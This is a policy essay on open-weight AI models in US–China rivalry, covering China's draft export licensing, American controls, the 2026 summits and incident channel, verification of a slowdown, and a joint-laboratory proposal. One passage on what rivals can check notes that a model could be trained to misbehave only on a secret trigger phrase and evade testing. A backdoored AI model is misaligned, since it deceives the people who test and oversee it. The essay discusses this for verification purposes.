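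Open releases receive a licence automatically, but companies must still tell the ministry what they are about to publish, so it could start refusing some releases. A temporary registration requirement took effect immediately. Companies must name the recipient, the destination country and the intended use, which is difficult for a file that anyone can download anonymously. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases by 22 October, according to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

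The draft did not stop the release most relevant to the ministry's stated fears. In early November, while the public consultation was still open, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model that matched Claude Mythos 5 in British hacking tests. The draft may have prompted Moonshot to remove hacking data from the model before releasing it, but a company worried about its reputation abroad could have done the same without pressure.

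In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an October commentary, CNAS saw the draft as a sign of a potential shift away from Beijing's long embrace of open models. So far the government has gained a way to restrict open releases but has not used it on a major one. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) reported that the ministry calls the revision routine and denies that it targets any country. But 谢 and 黄 report that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China promotes, will get easier access to some technology. That is closer to the selective sharing of the Non-Proliferation Treaty than to publication, and it gives China something to offer friendly governments. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, likewise finds that official Chinese documents repeatedly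 link international AI cooperation with help for developing countries.

### Developers that closed their models

Companies have changed course more visibly than governments, both toward and away from open release. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published, and in 2026 the company released Muse Spark as a closed model. Alibaba publishes most of its Qwen models but offered Qwen3-Max, its largest in September 2025, only through its own service.

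R1 pushed other companies toward open weights. Baidu's chief executive had long argued that closed models were better, but the company released its Ernie 4.5 models openly in June 2025. Within days of R1's release, OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company had been on the wrong side of history about open source, and it released two open-weight models that August.

This pattern fits the model in *Why Open Source?*, in which only developers that are behind publish their models. Baidu opened its models after DeepSeek had overtaken it, and OpenAI published models weaker than its best. Meta fits less well, since it closed its models while it was trailing. Commercial motives explain most of these decisions, and a government that wants open models to continue cannot rely on those motives. State backing has played a substantial part in China, but *Beyond DeepSeek*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred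 AI, cautions that this backing is not guaranteed to last.

### What is public about classified AI work

Both governments acknowledge using AI for military and intelligence purposes but reveal very little about how well it works. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. But the US government publishes only totals for its intelligence spending, which exceeds $100 billion a year, so outsiders can't tell how much of it pays for AI. The Biden administration's national security memorandum on AI, issued in October 2024 before the release of R1, had a classified annex. The Trump administration's June 2026 memorandum also provides for one, so this practice continued even as open models improved.

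China does not publish even its total intelligence budget, but its armed forces do advertise for suppliers. CSET counted nearly 2,900 AI-related defence contract notices from 2023 and 2024. The October draft would ban exports of models trained on the state's key sensitive data, which suggests that the ministry behind it thinks such models exist or soon will.

It is unclear whether the United States or China has secretly trained a leading model of its own. Doing so would require a large data centre and top researchers, whose colleagues would notice their absence. Further training of an existing model would require far fewer such researchers. Public sources therefore give some reason to doubt that either state has secretly trained a leading model, but almost no reason to doubt that smaller secret programmes exist.

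### Whether a ban or export control could work

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can work on open weights only at the right chokepoints, most obviously the developer before release. Beijing could stop its companies from publishing weights, by law or less formal pressure. Washington would find this harder. American export rules generally do not cover technology that its owner has made public, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code. No court has settled whether that protection extends to model weights.

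Hosted models are much easier to control than open-weight ones, which no government can switch off once people have downloaded them. Khawam recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to let any foreign person use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide.

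The two countries have taken opposite approaches to controlling AI models. The American directive treated the use of a hosted model as an export, while American rules do not restrict published weights. The Chinese draft exempts hosted access and covers the transfer of the model itself. Chinese officials are worried about losing the technology, while American officials were worried about who could use the capability. Trivium China, a research firm, described the pressure on Chinese open models in July as the "same standoff, squeezing from opposite ends of the pipeline", with Beijing limiting what goes out and Washington limiting what comes in.

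An American import ban could reach some users, but not a ransomware gang in another country. Agencies can forbid Chinese models in their own systems and write the same condition into contracts, as the House chairs recommended in November. A ban on private use would be harder to enforce and more expensive. Since February 2026, Chinese models have handled more than 30% of the text that American companies process through the marketplace OpenRouter, according to figures China Daily cites, although OpenRouter's customers are not typical. Soon after R1's release, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to outlaw imports of Chinese AI technology, but Congress did not pass it. The government could press cloud companies to stop hosting the largest models, but it could do little about a small model on a laptop or a Chinese model that someone has renamed and built into another product. Compulsory kill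 switches would fail too, since users could remove them like any other safeguard.

A ban on future releases would matter more, because models go out of date quickly. If China stopped every release for a year and nobody else filled the gap, the best open model would go from about four months behind the best public closed models to about sixteen. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months for task length, closed models could then do tasks about 22 times as long as the open model could, compared with about twice as long now. Criminals would keep the tools they already have, but could get better ones only by stealing or buying them.

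The same delay would give governments back the long lead that open models are supposed to deny them. A ban that worked would therefore reduce both misuse and whatever restraint openness places on governments. A ban by one country alone would reduce both by less. If the United States stopped its companies from publishing, the strongest open models would still be available, because they are Chinese. If China did so, open models from Amazon, Mistral and others would remain, though these are several months behind the Chinese ones.

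### Whether open models restrained either government

The two governments' responses count against the claim that open models reduce rivalry. Officials in both capitals talk about open models as a way to win customers, gain influence and set technical standards. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) argues that the Chinese Communist Party treats advanced AI systems as instruments of great-power competition, and the American Action Plan describes its purpose in similar terms. Controls also tightened as open models got closer to the frontier, whereas governments should have relaxed them if the restraint argument were right. The timing is not conclusive, because closed models became far better at hacking during the same months, which would have alarmed both governments anyway.

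An advocate of openness can still make a reasonable case from the same events. Two years after a congressional commission called for a new Manhattan Project, Congress has not visibly funded one, and the programme that was likened to it is mostly open science. Both governments have also written rules that lift controls on what is already public. Biden's rule would have released closed models from control as open ones improved. China's draft excludes published technology, and the commerce ministry promises to remove items from its list once they are no longer advanced, according to iFeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Under such rules, each strong open release narrows the range of technology that a state tries to keep secret. Beijing also kept an easy route for open releases in controls aimed partly at hacking tools, although it could have ended such releases altogether.

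The range of AI capabilities that governments can keep secret is shrinking, but it still includes those that matter most to a rival, such as agents built for defence and models trained on state secrets. There is also a simpler explanation for why Washington has not launched a Manhattan Project for AI. American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year of their own and their investors' money on AI, and the government can buy the results.

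Nobody can observe what the two governments would have done without strong open models, and the absence of a public crash programme is weak evidence of whether those models restrain them. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Congress had a 20% chance of funding such a programme by the end of 2026 if open models had no effect, and a 10% chance if they restrained governments. The chance of seeing no programme would be 80% in the first case and 90% in the second. Someone who initially thought the two cases equally likely should raise their estimate that open models restrain governments from 50% to about 53%. Even this small increase assumes that any programme would be public.

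Records of why officials turned a project down would be much better evidence, such as a budget paper rejecting a secret model because a free one would soon match it. But these records may stay classified for decades. Beijing's decisions on its new licences should provide evidence sooner. If it keeps approving open models that can hack as well as the best American ones, its officials probably think China gains more from wide adoption than from a secret advantage. If it starts refusing them, they will have decided that the most capable models are worth keeping to themselves.

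## Whether open models have helped the two powers cooperate

CAISI tested DeepSeek's models without needing Beijing's permission, because anyone can download them. Chinese researchers can examine OpenAI's open-weight models just as freely. The fourth step in the case for openness, that rivals can inspect the same models, therefore holds for any model with public weights. Much less evidence supports the fifth step, that such inspection makes cooperation easier. The United States and China resumed talks about AI in 2026, but a closed American model seems to have prompted the talks.

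### What a rival can check

Suppose Moonshot announces that its next model cannot build a working browser attack and will not help with biological weapons. If the weights are public, American testers can check both claims without telling Moonshot. They can also retrain the model, as an attacker would, to see how long the refusals last. To confirm that everyone is discussing the same model, they can compute a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one weight. The developer of a hosted model, by contrast, could recognise the testers' accounts and give them a better-behaved version, or replace the model after the test.

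Even with the weights, testers could miss a model trained to misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret phrase, because they would see nothing wrong unless they tried that phrase. They might find evidence of this in the training data, but few developers publish it.

| What a rival wants to know | What it can learn from public weights | What else it would need |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | A minimum, which more testing may raise | Nothing |
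| What it refuses, and how easily users can change that | Nearly everything | Nothing |
| Whether it has hidden flaws or triggers | Some of them | Training data and code |
| Whether the developer has a better model | Nothing | Access to the company, or spies |
| How much computing power a state has, and what it is training | Very little | Monitoring of chips and data centres |
| What an army does with the model | Nothing | Inspection of military systems |

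### Whether to put open models on the agenda

Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, and Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who worked on the study of filtered training data, argued in The Wire China in June 2026 that open-weight models are an unusually good subject for cooperation. Either country can check a public model against a standard without trusting the other. Both governments also want their open developers to thrive, and a disaster involving an open model, which Loke and Casper call a possible "Chernobyl moment", could turn the public in both countries against such models.

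Loke and Casper propose a working group of technical and policy experts that would meet regularly to compare concerns and methods. If that went well, the group could write shared standards for high-risk open models and eventually help set limits for closed ones. Both countries already do some of this work separately. A think tank linked to the Chinese government has tested 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks, much as CAISI tests Chinese models. Loke and Casper admit that either side might be tempted to use safety standards to harm the other's companies.

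In a Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) advise keeping open-source policy, chip controls and Chinese access to American models out of talks between the two countries. Almost all of China's models are open, so Beijing would see pressure to restrict them as an attempt to hold back its companies. Washington would also be asking China to restrict open models while encouraging them at home. MacCarthy and Schonander want experts to exchange testing methods and safety techniques without trading concessions. They recall that at the last official talks, in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

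MacCarthy and Schonander welcome joint technical work on making open models safer, so they disagree with Loke and Casper mainly about what the talks should aim for. Loke and Casper hope for common standards, while MacCarthy and Schonander do not think the goal should be a treaty or even shared norms. Exchanging methods would be enough to spread better tests or better ways to filter training data, but it would not stop one careless developer from publishing what the others had held back. To prevent that, somebody would eventually have to ask for limits on releases.

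In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) suggests a way to impose such limits without bargaining over them. Auditors would test every model before release for risks in cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, and the United States could require sites such as Hugging Face to host only those foreign open models that had passed. This would put much the same pressure on Chinese developers that the Brookings commentary warns against, but through an American rule rather than a demand at the talks. The rule would not cover Chinese hosting sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope, where a determined user could still download the weights.

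### The talks of 2026

MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival of the talks to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model publicly. Five weeks later, Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, which the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep the models away from "nonstate actors".

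In September Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts this proposal with Trump's public statements. Two days before meeting Xi, Trump told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of the meeting, he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". According to the Chinese account, quoted in *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026), Xi told Trump that the two sides could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", and Trump supported closer cooperation.

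Both governments then announced a channel for AI incidents, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House also announced a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet did not define what counts as an incident. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

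The leaders met again for an hour on 19 November, at a regional summit in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military uses of AI. He described the agreement once as covering "any military decisions" that AI makes, and once as covering only major military operations (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The narrower version would not cover an army that used AI to pick thousands of minor targets without launching a major operation.

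China's account was vaguer, saying that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, 2026) notes that the military agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Public weights would not help anyone check whether either side is keeping it, because an army can run the same model with or without an officer approving each decision.

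### Whether open models brought them together

| Summit | What the two sides agreed on AI | Evidence that they discussed open models |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | To hold a dialogue | American media listed misuse of open-source tools as a planned topic |
| Washington, September | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | None in the official statements that reporters quoted |
| Shenzhen, November | Human involvement in military decisions, by the American account | None in the official statements that reporters quoted |

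According to Loke and Casper, the May agenda also included autonomous weapons and unexpected behaviour by AI systems. Neither government confirmed the agenda. After Shenzhen, Bessent mentioned "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, but he did so in a television interview, as a reason for American companies to stay ahead. Officials have probably discussed open models in some form, but there is no public sign that they agreed on anything about them.

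Fear of misuse explains the talks better than shared technology does. Bessent's protocol and Xi's remark about misuse both concern what other people might do with AI. Xiao (2026) of Tsinghua University in Beijing, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls misuse by non-state groups perhaps the most promising area for early cooperation. Xiao suggests that the two governments agree on critical infrastructure to protect and list unacceptable cyber activities. Open models add to the fear of misuse because criminals can download them. But a government that wants to keep powerful models away from criminals has a reason to stop their publication, so this kind of cooperation could lead to fewer open models.

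Non-state misuse explains only part of this cooperation, because the incident channel also covers accidents and the Shenzhen agreement concerns armies. Governments also did not need strong open models to reach modest agreements about AI. In November 2024, two months before DeepSeek published R1, Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that each government would have kept to this policy regardless of what the other did. The same may be true of the Shenzhen agreement.

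Moonshot's Kimi K3, the open model that came closest to the American frontier that summer, made relations worse. Xiao says that after its release, the argument in Washington over distillation escalated, Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and China's commerce ministry accused the United States of double standards. Xiao has an obvious interest in stressing American hostility, but also criticises Beijing for not setting out an agenda for the talks.

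Xiao is more hopeful about the Hugging Face intrusion, and sees Hugging Face's use of a Chinese open model in its defence as a sign of how much international cooperation matters. But Hugging Face used a model that Z.ai had published, and neither government had to do anything.

Open models may also make the incident channel less useful. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao warns that a government could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. Suppose an American company's AI agent accidentally breaks into a Chinese power station. If the agent ran on the company's own service, the company could check its records and Washington could explain what had happened, perhaps within hours. If someone had instead run a downloaded model on rented machines, Washington would have no such records and could only deny involvement, which Beijing might not believe.

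### Slowing down together

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They believe that companies are close to fully automating AI research and that this would bring serious risks. If AI systems did the research, new abilities might arrive faster than anyone could test them or prepare defences. In September Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again.

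The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, examined the letter in August. It found reasonable evidence that automation was advancing, but noted that the letter did not justify its claims in detail and that "pacing" could mean many things. IFP suggests agreeing in advance which kinds of automated research are too dangerous. A company that crossed that threshold would move staff and chips into safety research, defence, or getting existing AI to more users. AI could still improve faster under such an agreement than it does today.

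The United States and China would each want proof that the other was complying. IFP describes four ways to provide it:

- Meters in a data centre record signs such as power use, from which inspectors infer what kind of work the chips are doing.
- Secure hardware in the chips themselves produces evidence of how their owner uses them.
- Inspectors automatically rerun a small sample of the computing work and check that the results match.
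- An AI system that both sides trust reads confidential records, reports only whether anyone broke the agreement, and then has its memory wiped.

None of these verification methods is ready, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide work on them. IFP wants the US government and industry to build test clusters and a pilot data centre, and to run a contest with prizes for teams that break mock agreements undetected. It also recommends using the dialogue with China to discuss which methods each side would accept. Until the methods work, a reliable agreement would probably require large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres, which would be closer to pausing AI development than to pacing it.

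Open weights would make any such agreement harder to keep. If American companies stopped improving their models for a year while Chinese developers of open models, now about four months behind, kept up their present pace, the open models would catch up in four months and finish the year eight months ahead. In practice the Chinese developers would probably slow down, because they would have fewer new American models and papers to learn from. Still, no American company would want to risk falling behind, so the agreement would have to include the Chinese developers.

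Someone outside the agreement could also keep improving a public model, much as Moonshot turned Kimi K3 into K3.1 Pro. This would take far fewer chips than building a new model, so inspectors watching only the largest data centres might miss it. Because nobody can withdraw a public model, the parties would have to apply their limits before release.

Another difficulty is that armies and businesses can build on the same open model. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AI is badly suited to arms control because its civilian and military uses look alike. Inspectors would have to examine both economic and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies adopt standards, such as watermarks or distinct hardware, that make military systems recognisable.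 An army running a downloaded model could remove a software watermark, but would find it harder to disguise distinct hardware.

Inspectors could still use open models as a common reference. The two governments could define a threshold by comparison with a named public model, which both could test, instead of arguing over secret scores. They could also practise rerunning computing work on an open model without exposing anything confidential. The trusted AI inspector might itself need to be an open model, because neither government would let the other's closed model read its records. Public weights alone might not reassure them enough, because the model could contain hidden triggers, so a model released with its training data and code, like *K2-Horizon*, would be a better choice. These uses would need only a few suitable models, which would not have to be near the frontier.

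IFP also wants the United States to extend its lead over China, which it puts at about eight months, to more than two years in the best case. To do this, it proposes tighter chip controls, better protection of weights and action against distillation. IFP thinks a longer lead would give Washington more time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations. But in Stafford and Trager's model of sharing in return for restraint, a leader that is too far ahead has little reason to make a deal. China might also refuse to discuss limits with a government that was trying to triple its lead.

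### A joint laboratory

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that the two countries build their most advanced AI together. They fear that a country falling behind in an AI race might attack the leader while it still could. They also think AI's civilian benefits are too large for either country to give it up as it might give up missiles. But a model costs almost nothing to copy, so a leader that shared its best model could remove the other side's disadvantage at once.

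Goldstein and Salib considered a simple promise to share models and rejected it, because either country could build a better model in secret and hand over a worse one. Open weights have the same weakness. They propose instead to merge leading laboratories from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into one they call OpenSeek. It would hire the best researchers from both countries, and both governments would put their AI investment into it. As long as OpenSeek remained the best laboratory in the world, each government would know that it had access to the best models.

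A joint laboratory would have two large advantages over publishing weights: criminals could not download its models, and staff from each country could watch the training runs, which outsiders cannot do when only the weights are published. It would resemble the international authority that the United States proposed for atomic energy in 1946. Other countries would be left out, however, and might think the two powers were dividing the technology between themselves.

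Goldstein and Salib's plan for a joint laboratory would not prevent secret additions. Each country would receive its own fine-tuned version of a common base model, and its army could train that version further on classified data. Each government would also have to trust that the other was not keeping its best researchers and ideas for a hidden national project. The plan relies on high pay and enormous resources to keep the joint laboratory ahead, but a government seeking a military advantage might accept a smaller project with a few important secrets.

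Goldstein and Salib also want the two countries to split the computing power for running models roughly equally, because the same model is worth much less to a country that can run only a few copies. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China. If the split covered all AI computing power, the United States would have to give up about 45% of its own. But three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries.
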